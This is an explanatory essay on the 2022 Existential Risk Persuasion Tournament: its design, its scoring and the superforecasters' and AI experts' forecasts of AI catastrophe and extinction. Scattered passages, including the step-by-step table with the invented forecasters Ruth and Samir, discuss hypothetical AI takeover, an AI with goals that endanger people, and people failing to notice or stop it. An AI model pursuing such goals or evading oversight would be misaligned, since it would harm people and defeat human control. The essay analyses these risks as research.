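# Forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

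## How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats would kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2100. For AI, the median expert gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave median estimates of 2.13% and 0.38%. Rose Hadshar lists these four figures in a post she wrote with FRI.

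Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock run FRI, a research group that aims to make forecasting more useful for practical decisions. Tetlock is the University of Pennsylvania psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the superforecasters. Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and one of FRI's research directors, gave a long interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says the project dates back to the summer of 2021. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had published a table of his personal risk estimates in his book *The Precipice*, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made at least one of those risks vivid. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what a large group of informed people thought about such risks, but found only individual guesses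 in books and policy reports and a quick poll from a conference.

### Who took part

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of online volunteers, named the top 2% each year superforecasters and put them on teams together. They forecast events that news reports could settle within two years, such as foreign elections, changes in the price of gold and protests in a given country, and nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2100.

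Karger approached superforecasters personally and through a forum where they coordinate. Three told him that they did not consider these risks serious and would not enjoy forecasting them, so a few of the most dismissive people chose not to take part.

Experts were harder to find because no list of experts on human extinction exists. FRI wrote to people in academic laboratories, industry and think tanks who had worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk or climate change, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. It asked for at least three hours a week for three to four months and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently classified the applicants by publications and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements after a group discussion. (A reader quotes the full study's account of this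 process in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).) FRI selected more AI experts than climate experts because more of the questions were about AI.

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, since they were the ones willing to spend four months on the project and nobody knows what larger population they represent. The label "domain expert" is also looser than it sounds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with, though they were only a small fraction of the total.

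FRI's tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post reverses these two figures, but its own table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if there were only 80. All participants had to forecast the main risks, whatever their specialty, but the domain-expert medians for AI include only the AI specialists, of whom 30 answered on catastrophe and 29 on extinction. The 12% median for catastrophe is therefore the midpoint between the 15th and 16th of 30 ranked answers.

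### What counted as a catastrophe

In the XPT, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or roughly 800 million people at the 2022 population. Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed perhaps a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

Extinction means that fewer than 5,000 humans remain, which is a much stricter condition than the loss of civilization. A war that destroyed every large city and left a few hundred thousand people alive on islands and in bunkers would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

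For each definition, FRI asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100. The probabilities are cumulative, so a forecast for 2100 includes everything that might happen before 2050. Participants had to estimate the chance that AI would cause the deaths, not the chance that the deaths would occur in a century with a lot of AI.

Neither of FRI's definitions would cover a future in which AI systems took permanent control of the world and left eight billion people alive and fed but with no say over what happened next. Many writers on the subject care about such outcomes, and this one could well meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His 10% estimate for AI therefore answers a broader question than the superforecasters' 0.38%, and it also runs to 2120.

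Karger argues that precise wording is needed to compare forecasts. When FRI looked at earlier statements about AI risk, the definitions ranged from people finding AI annoying to AI wiping out the species. People using such different definitions could give different probabilities without disagreeing, or the same probability despite a large disagreement. FRI spent about six months on its definitions, and Karger describes giving participants about three pages on what would count as an AI-caused catastrophe. Deaths are a better basis for comparison than loss of control because a referee in 2100 could count the population but couldn't certify that a loss of control was permanent. People who agree on every fact may also disagree about whether humanity has lost its potential. However, forecasts based on deaths don't distinguish someone who expects a bleak future in which everyone is alive from someone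 who expects a good one.

### The four stages

The tournament began in private. Each participant submitted forecasts before seeing those of anyone else taking part.

FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate online teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together. The teams discussed the questions, and members revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two groups debated the questions and updated their forecasts again. In the fourth, each team reviewed the other teams' forecasts, and members could change their own if they saw something new.

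In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament's forecasts, Matt Clancy describes the same progression from separate to mixed groups and notes that people resubmitted individual forecasts after the merger. The teams never had to agree on a number, so participants could keep their original estimates after four months of discussion.

At every stage, FRI asked for reasons as well as probabilities. Each team also wrote a rationale summarizing the main arguments its members had made for their different forecasts. The whole exchange took place in writing on a web platform and came to more than five million words. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

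Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the headline figures are the forecasts as of that day. FRI then used a postmortem survey to ask some questions that the main tournament had left out. These included the risk from engineered pathogens, which the tournament's funders had considered too sensitive, and the chance of extinction if human-level AI arrives by 2070.

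### Fifty-nine questions or 172

Clancy and McCluskey both put the number of questions at 59. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives 172, of which 38 had known answers when the institute wrote it.

The most likely explanation is that 59 is the number of topics and 172 is the total when each dated part of a topic is counted separately. AI extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 would then be one topic with three parts, and 172 divided by 59 is close to three. Question 51 fits this reading, since Alexander describes it as asking when artificial general intelligence will exist, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as judge, while FRI's list of coming resolutions includes the part that asks whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists.

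Every participant forecast the existential risks and also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. McCluskey recalls that the organizers assigned each person at least 15 questions and encouraged them to answer more.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

For questions that resolve by 2030, FRI could pay for accuracy in the usual way. It put money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and promised to divide it using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected result when they report what they believe.

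The Brier score is a familiar example. A forecaster who reports probability *r* for an event receives a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not. If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. For example, if she believes the probability is 20%, her expected penalty is 0.16 if she reports 20% and 0.17 if she reports 10%.

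A forecaster who believes *p* but reports *r* incurs an expected extra penalty of (*p* − *r*)². For someone who believes 0.38% and reports zero, that is about 0.000014, which gives them almost no incentive to report their true belief. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a paper on how to design such a tournament, lists ten challenges, including the need to give forecasters a reason to draw fine distinctions among very small probabilities.

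Bonuses for accuracy don't work well for forecasts about 2050 and 2100. A ten-dollar bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be alive to collect a bonus for predicting it. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted the answers of the superforecasters and of the experts in the field. FRI paid them based on the accuracy of those predictions, which it could check as soon as the other answers were in.

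*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organizer splits forecasters into two independent teams and gives each person a prize inversely proportional to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. In an invented example, the five people on the other team put the chance of some disaster by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 4%, 9% and 30%, so their median is 4%. Dana privately believes 10% but predicts that the team's median will be 5%. Omar privately believes 3% but predicts 8%. Dana is off by one point and Omar by four, so the squared distances are 1 and 16, and Dana's prize is sixteen times Omar's. Omar's own belief was closer to the median than Dana's, but the prize depends only on their predictions of the median.

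Suppose Lena has good evidence that the real risk is 15% and enters 15%. She is eleven points away from the other team's 4%, so her squared distance is 121, and she earns less than a hundredth of what Dana does. The payment rewards understanding what the other team thinks, so it can't show whether 4% is a good estimate of the disaster's probability. If the whole team makes the same mistake, a forecaster who recognizes it earns less by entering a more accurate number.

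Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why such a game could produce considered estimates. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same figure. They could all write zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. But suppose that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know that someone in the game does. Matching her then requires doing the work too, as long as people who work hard expect to reach the same figure. This rules out the outcomes in which everyone writes zero or 100 million.

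That last condition matters a great deal. The paper addresses the case of a person with private information by considering a team of 50 whose members share what they find. If each has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a percent. This answers the objection about an overlooked article in an obscure language. But it is little help to Lena if the other team has read everything she has and draws a different conclusion, which was the usual situation in the XPT.

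Some evidence suggests that the method works on questions whose answers can be checked. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public, divided into three equal groups, answered short-run questions with known outcomes. One group gave its views without a reward, another earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. In the design paper, Karger and colleagues still recommend caution. They call measures of this kind a silver standard, meaning an imperfect proxy whose credibility depends on predicting things that can be checked. Whether the method is credible for forecasts about 2100 is disputed.

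The XPT also departed from the theory of reciprocal scoring. In the theory, accurate forecasters predict the forecasts of other accurate forecasters, so their best guess about the other team is also their best guess about the world. In the XPT, each participant predicted the forecasts of two groups, and those groups disagreed. Someone who expected the superforecasters to say 0.4% and the experts to say 3% could not believe both figures. Paying for accurate predictions of the two groups therefore tested how well participants understood each other, but did little to draw out their own beliefs about the risk.

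FRI's headline numbers for 2050 and 2100, including the 12%, the 3% and the superforecasters' figures, are what participants said they believed, with no money at stake. Hadshar lists incentives among the features that distinguish the XPT from ordinary expert surveys, which is true of the tournament as a whole but not of these answers. Karger says explicitly that they were unpaid. This is reassuring in one respect, because participants had no financial reason to move their answers toward the crowd's.

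FRI paid separate cash prizes for persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations. FRI hoped the prizes would encourage participants to share their best arguments with people who disagreed with them, instead of keeping them to themselves as competitors might.

### Why the results are medians

Dana's imaginary panel shows the reason for using medians. Its five answers have a median of 4% and a mean of 9.2%, and the gap comes almost entirely from the one person who said 30%. If that person had said 90%, the mean would rise to 21.2% and the median would stay at 4%. On questions where thoughtful people give answers thousands of times apart, the highest few answers can largely determine the mean.

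The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across the XPT's 38 resolved questions, the group's median forecast beat the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Those questions were short-run, so the result supports pooling forecasts in general more than it supports any particular forecast for 2100.

A median of 0.38% means that half the superforecasters answered 0.38% or less, but it doesn't show how high the rest went. If a minority answered 30%, their forecasts could add more to an estimate of expected deaths than everyone else's combined. Medians for separate risks also don't add up to the median for all of them together, even though one person's figures for mutually exclusive causes would. FRI asked about total risk separately.

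## What the two groups forecast, and what they left for other futures

Hadshar gives these medians for the AI questions at all three dates:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

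The experts' median is higher than the superforecasters' in every column, but the ratio between them shrinks at later dates. For catastrophe, the experts' median is 35 times the superforecasters' by 2030, about seven times by 2050 and 5.6 times by 2100. For extinction, the ratios at those dates are 200, 37 and eight. The gap in percentage points widens, from a third of a point for catastrophe by 2030 to almost ten points by 2100. Hadshar also lists estimates from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, which fall between the two groups' estimates. Metaculus forecasters gave a 3.99% chance of an AI failure that cuts the population by more than 10% by 2100, and a 1.9% chance of one that cuts it by more than 95%.

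Since the forecasts are cumulative, subtracting each from the next shows when each group expected the danger to come. Between 2030 and 2050 the superforecasters' median for catastrophe rises by 0.72 percentage points, or about 0.036 points a year. Between 2050 and 2100 it rises by 1.40 points, or 0.028 a year. The experts' median rises by 0.23 points a year in the earlier period and 0.14 in the later one. By both medians, then, a typical year in the 2030s or 2040s is somewhat more dangerous than a typical year after 2050. The groups differ on the timing of extinction. The superforecasters put 0.35 of their 0.38 points after 2050, while the experts put 1.9 of their 3 points there.

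### Would an AI catastrophe kill everyone?

Subtracting the extinction forecast from the catastrophe forecast gives the probability of a catastrophe short of extinction, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity but at least 5,000 people survive. Subtracting the catastrophe forecast from 100% gives the remainder, the probability of no AI catastrophe by the date in question. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives a rough chance that a catastrophe, if one happened, would end in extinction.

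| Quantity and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe short of extinction, superforecasters | 0.0099% | 0.70% | 1.75% |
| Catastrophe short of extinction, AI experts | 0.33% | 3.9% | 9% |
| Extinction given catastrophe, superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Extinction given catastrophe, AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Remainder, superforecasters | 99.99% | 99.27% | 97.87% |
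| Remainder, AI experts | 99.65% | 95% | 88% |

The two groups disagree mostly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen by 2100. They are fairly close on how likely one would be to cause extinction: the superforecasters' forecasts imply an 18% chance and the experts' imply 25%. The experts' extinction forecast is 7.9 times the superforecasters', which combines a 5.6-fold gap on catastrophe with a 1.4-fold gap on extinction given catastrophe.

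This doesn't hold for the earlier dates. By 2050 the experts' extinction forecast is 37 times as high as the superforecasters', the product of two nearly equal factors, 6.8 for catastrophe and 5.4 for extinction given catastrophe. By 2030 the factors are 35 and 5.7. The 2100 figures alone don't show that superforecasters expected an AI catastrophe in the next few decades, however unlikely, to almost always leave survivors.

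The same subtraction between dates shows that the two groups have similar ratios of added extinction risk to added catastrophe risk after 2050. The superforecasters add 1.40 points of catastrophe and 0.35 points of extinction, a ratio of 25%, while the experts add 7 points and 1.9 points, a ratio of 27%. Between 2030 and 2050, the ratios are 4% for the superforecasters and 23% for the experts. The superforecasters may have pictured the AI of the 2030s and 2040s as able to worsen a war or a pandemic but too weak to hunt down survivors, and later AI as much more capable. The medians can't confirm that, and the numbers behind them are less reliable than two decimal places suggest.

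### How far to trust the arithmetic

The ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the individual ratios. Suppose Ines gives catastrophe a 1% chance and extinction 0.9%, Jonas gives them 2% and 0.1%, and Mei gives them 10% and 0.4%. The group medians are 2% and 0.4%, so extinction appears to follow a fifth of catastrophes. But Ines's ratio is 90%, Jonas's is 5% and Mei's is 4%, so the median ratio is 5%. Subtraction has the same problem, though the error is smaller here. The difference between the medians is 1.6 percentage points, and the median of the individual differences is 1.9.

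The 18% and 25% could therefore be some way from what a typical member of either group believed. The remainders of 97.87% and 88%, however, are true medians of the individual remainders, because subtracting everyone's catastrophe forecast from 100% reverses the order of the forecasts but leaves the same person in the middle.

In principle, a slow extinction might not count as a catastrophe, because a catastrophe has to happen within five years and extinction has no such limit. This hardly matters for forecasts to 2100. To fall from 8 billion people to 5,000 in 78 years, the population would have to shrink by about 60% in an average five-year period, far above the 10% threshold for a catastrophe. Even if all births had stopped in 2022, many millions of people in their late seventies and older would still be alive in 2100. The difference would matter more for a forecast that ran to 2200 or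 beyond.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. A parallel survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives a sense of how large the error could be. A reader commenting on FRI's announcement pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the question format probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because the experts had settled views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still have changed their estimates substantially.

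The figures for 2030 are the most sensitive to errors in judging very small probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.0001%, or one in a million. If it had been one in a hundred thousand, extinction given catastrophe by 2030 would be 10% instead of 1%, and few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand. The 2100 figures, at 0.38% and above, are closer to the probabilities people have some practice judging.

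Individual superforecasters' first-round forecasts for AI extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an independent analysis of the tournament's data, counts between five and eight superforecasters who answered exactly zero on each of four extinction questions. Zero is hard to defend as a probability for something physically possible, and some of these people may have rounded down. The median is the same whether they meant zero or one in a billion. A geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, would be zero if even one such answer were included, so the analysis drops them before computing it.

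The confidence intervals FRI published around its medians show how precisely the sample estimates the median forecast among people like the participants. They don't measure how sure the participants were, though some readers have taken them that way. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the interval from the 88 superforecasters is only about twice the lower end. Even with an interval that narrow, the members of a group could agree closely on 1% while each thought the true figure might be ten times higher.

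### AI beside the other risks

These are the superforecasters' medians for AI and the other threats by 2100, with extinction again divided by catastrophe in the last column:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
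| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Hadshar adds together the figures for pathogens, which come from the survey after the tournament, to get 1.8% for biological catastrophe and 0.012% for biological extinction.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, but they thought AI five times as likely to cause human extinction. In their forecasts for 2030, nuclear weapons were 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe and ten times as likely to cause extinction. In their forecasts for 2050, AI was already the more likely cause of extinction.

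AI stands apart from the other threats in the last column of this table. Most people can picture a nuclear war or a plague that kills a billion people and then ends, because the weapons run out or the survivors are immune or far away. An AI system hostile to humans might keep killing. Superforecasters considered this unlikely, but far more likely for AI than for any other human-made threat.

That may help explain how they wanted to allocate resources. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share of each, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first for the $50 billion in the later survey. She attributes the preference for AI to participants seeing it as underfunded at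 the margin. A superforecaster who cares mainly about extinction could also favor AI based on the forecasts alone.

Superforecasters' median forecasts for the separate causes of catastrophe add up to about 8%, close to the 9.05% they gave when FRI asked for the total. For extinction, the separate forecasts add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total. Medians don't have to add up, and superforecasters may have chosen 1% for the total because it is a round number. Still, the gap is another reason to be cautious about the small probabilities.

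The median domain expert put the total risk from all causes at 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. These figures cover experts from every field, so subtracting the AI specialists' forecasts for AI (12% and 3%) would mix two groups. The superforecasters' AI and total forecasts come from the same group, so they can be compared. AI makes up about a quarter of their total for catastrophe and almost two-fifths for extinction.

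Experts and superforecasters disagreed about nuclear risk in a different way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the 13 nuclear experts gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.55% chance of nuclear extinction, while the superforecasters gave 4% and 0.074%. The experts' chance of catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their implied chance of extinction given a catastrophe was nearly four times as high. FRI suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause. For AI by 2100, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether one would lead to extinction.

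### What the remainder contains

A remainder of 98% covers both good and bad futures, so it is not a forecast that AI will turn out well. It includes worlds in which AI research stalls and nothing like AGI appears this century, and worlds in which AGI makes people healthier and richer. It also includes a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone, and an AI takeover, if neither causes mass deaths. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 million people would count too, because about 6% of the population is below the threshold for a catastrophe. An AI catastrophe in 2105 would also count, because the forecasts only run to 2100.

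FRI didn't ask XPT participants to divide the remaining probability among these futures, but it did ask about a wider list of bad outcomes in its 2023 study.

Superforecasters put the chance of any catastrophe by 2100 at 9.05% and the chance of one caused by AI at 2.13%. That leaves roughly a 7% chance of a catastrophe that AI did not cause, most likely a nuclear war or a pandemic, and about a 91% chance of no catastrophe. Experts from all fields put the chance of no catastrophe at 80%.

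### How much depends on AGI not arriving

A more useful division is between worlds with AGI and worlds without it. FRI asked about this in its closing survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Respondents weren't paid for accuracy and didn't discuss their answers, and some replied before ChatGPT's release and others after.

The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. It defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that raises world output in a single year above 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. The medians for AGI and TAI by 2070 come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the extinction forecasts come from her post on AI risk.

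| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.75% | 15% |
| AI extinction by 2100, from the main tournament | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The tournament forecasts in the third row are lower than the 0.38% and 3% above because they cover only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who also answered the survey. The other rows cover 23 experts.

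Superforecasters gave an 87% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2070. They left 98 percentage points for futures without an AI catastrophe. Futures with AGI by 2070 can account for at most 13 of those points, so at least 85 must be for futures without it. The experts left 88 points for futures without an AI catastrophe, and between 68 and 80 of those are for futures without AGI by 2070. Both groups therefore gave most of the probability of avoiding an AI catastrophe to futures in which AI hasn't replaced human labor by 2070.

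Superforecasters' doubts about AGI only partly explain their low forecasts of AI risk. Given AGI by 2070, their extinction forecast rises more than fourfold but still reaches only 1%. FRI didn't ask about catastrophe given AGI, but the other forecasts imply an upper limit. If every AI catastrophe happened in a world with AGI by 2070, the chance of one in such a world would be the superforecasters' 2.13% forecast for catastrophe divided by their 13% forecast for AGI, or about 16%. That leaves at least an 84% chance that such a world gets through the century without an AI catastrophe. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 60% for the experts, so their forecasts are compatible with a catastrophe in most worlds that have AGI by 2070.

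In both groups' forecasts, more than half of the extinction risk comes from futures where AGI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by then and a 1% chance of extinction if it arrives, which multiply to 0.13%, or 58% of their 0.225% total. The remaining 0.095 percentage points come from the 87% of futures where AGI arrives after 2070 or not at all, which implies a 0.11% chance of extinction in those futures. For experts, 20% times 6% gives 1.2%, or 60% of their 2% total, and the implied chance of extinction without AGI by 2070 is 1%.

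Going by these four conditional figures, the timing of AGI explains little of the disagreement about extinction. The two groups differed more on how dangerous AI would be, whether or not AGI arrived by 2070. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 20% for AGI by 2070 and kept their other estimates, their extinction forecast would have risen from 0.225% to 0.29%. If they had instead kept their own 13% and adopted the experts' estimates of the risk with and without AGI by 2070, it would have risen to 1.65%, most of the way to the experts' 2%.

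TAI accounts for less of the superforecasters' forecast for AI extinction. They gave TAI a 3.75% chance and extinction given TAI a 1% chance, which multiply to under 0.04%, about a sixth of that forecast. Experts gave extinction a 3% chance given TAI and a 6% chance given AGI, which looks odd if TAI is the more dramatic event. Perhaps they took a year of 15% growth as a sign that the economy and the people in it were still in good shape.

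Experts' forecast of extinction risk in a world with AGI was six times superforecasters' by 2100, but only a little over twice theirs by 2200. Superforecasters placed two-thirds of the risk to 2200 after 2100, while experts placed only a seventh there. So part of the probability that superforecasters left in the remainder was for extinction after 2100.

This arithmetic depends on a flawed survey question. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the survey told respondents to assume AGI by 2070 and then asked for the probability of human extinction, without naming a cause or defining the term. Hadshar treats the answers as forecasts of AI extinction, and many respondents probably understood the question that way. Read literally, though, it covers extinction from any cause, so the answers should be compared with the totals for all causes. Those totals are 1% for superforecasters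 and 6% for experts, the same as each group's answers assuming AGI. On this reading, assuming AGI did not change the typical forecaster's estimate of extinction risk.

Few participants can have believed that, and the experts' total comes from a larger and more varied group. But some participants may have included nuclear war and pandemics in their answers. If so, the fourfold rise overstates the effect of AGI, and 0.13% is too high an estimate of the risk of extinction through AGI.

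### "Advanced AI" by 2060

The superforecasters' 13% probability of AGI by 2070 fits poorly with their median date for "advanced AI" in the tournament itself, which was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI experts who answered gave a median of 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100.

To count as advanced AI, a single system had to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The tests are hard, but a system could pass all four without being able to nurse a patient or fix a roof, and it might cost more than the workers it was meant to replace. A forecaster can therefore think AI will more likely than not pass the tests by 2060 and still consistently doubt that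 it will replace human labor by 2070.

Other answers are harder to reconcile. About 30 superforecasters gave median probabilities of 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100 that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Interpolating linearly between the last two dates gives 42% by 2070, about three times the survey's 13%. Bostrom might accept a lower standard than full substitution for human labor, but it would have to be much lower to explain the whole difference.

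Hadshar also finds contradictions within the survey. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI will arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it a probability of at least 50% by 2070. Among all the experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. The AI experts gave TAI a 15% chance by 2070 but gave the same growth in world output only a 5% chance by 2100, although the definitions match and the second question covers 30 more years. They probably thought of stories about AI when they read "transformative AI", and of the world economy's record when asked only about growth.

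Hadshar also put the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs, spending and efficiency into Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation for TAI. The result was about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, compared with the 3.75% that superforecasters gave when asked directly. She warns against treating the 35% as their opinion, because the model's other assumptions are Cotra's. Even so, when FRI asked superforecasters directly about AGI or TAI, they gave later dates than their other answers imply.

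Expecting AGI sooner would close only a small part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts on AI extinction. If the superforecasters gave a 42% chance of AGI by 2070 instead of 13%, and kept their conditional forecasts the same, their chance of AI extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.225% to about 0.48%, a quarter of the experts' forecast in the same survey.

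## The case for low probabilities

Superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance even if AGI arrived by 2070, so they must have had reasons for optimism besides doubting that AGI would arrive by then. Those reasons appear in the XPT team rationales, which Hadshar sorts into arguments for and against danger, and in a follow-up study. For that study, in April and May 2023, FRI brought together eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were much more worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes the skeptics at length under aliases such as Blake and Flint. FRI chose them for the quality of their reasoning as well as their low forecasts, so they probably make the case better than a typical superforecaster would. By the end of the study, the skeptics' median forecast was a 0.12% chance that AI would cause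 an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

### Many steps, each uncertain

The skeptics' favorite argument was that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100 for AI to kill everyone. Three of them named it as their main disagreement with the other group. The table illustrates the argument with two invented forecasters, Ruth and Samir. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and each running total is the product of the percentages so far.

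| Step | Ruth | Running total | Samir | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to overpower humanity exists early enough | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Such an AI has goals that endanger people | 30% | 15% | 60% | 48% |
| People fail to notice or stop it in time | 30% | 4.5% | 60% | 28.8% |
| It kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 40% | 1.8% | 70% | 20.2% |
| It continues until fewer than 5,000 people are left | 20% | 0.36% | 50% | 10.1% |

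Ruth gives every step a probability of at least 20%, but her forecasts are only 1.8% for catastrophe and 0.36% for extinction, close to the superforecasters' 2.13% and 0.38%. Samir's probabilities for the steps are at most two and a half times hers, but these differences compound, making his extinction forecast 28 times as high.

A common mistake with this method is to estimate the probability of one step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose Ruth's 30% for people failing to stop a dangerous AI comes from thinking about faulty AI systems in general. Her estimate should cover only systems that can already overpower humanity, and people might fail to stop those 60% of the time. Changing 30% to 60% doubles both of her forecasts.

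A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) matches the superforecasters' 0.38% to a scenario with one probability of 20% and three of 10%, but multiplying these gives only 0.02%. One way to get exactly 0.38% is to assume that two of the 10% events are independent and that either would be enough to complete the chain. The chance of at least one happening is then 19%, and 20% × 10% × 19% is 0.38%, which is 19 times the result when both are required.

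Nor does multiplying steps guarantee a tiny answer: the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did it too, and got about 5% by 2070.

Teshi, one of the concerned participants, objected that survival also takes many steps. Suppose humanity survives only if researchers learn to control advanced AI, every leading developer uses their methods, and nobody else builds a dangerous system. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of disaster. Teshi called the skeptics' style of reasoning "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure".

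The probabilities of survival and extinction must add up to 100%, so the two calculations would agree if both were right. They differ because each forecaster lists what one outcome requires and gives all the remaining probability to the other. Skeptics can defend survival as the default by pointing to humanity's long record of surviving, and concerned participants answer that humanity has never encountered anything smarter than itself. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can't resolve this disagreement, so the many-steps argument is only as strong as the case for treating survival as the default.

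The deadline also lowers the probability. Blake compared the forecast to predicting that a car will crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1, when there is only reason to believe that it may crash somewhere on the highway. Blake gave an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.2% chance, but reported having given extinction by 2200 a 4% chance on another platform. The 4% may include causes other than AI. James, another skeptic, argued that it would take time to build such an AI, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to kill everyone.

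### Whether AI gets that far

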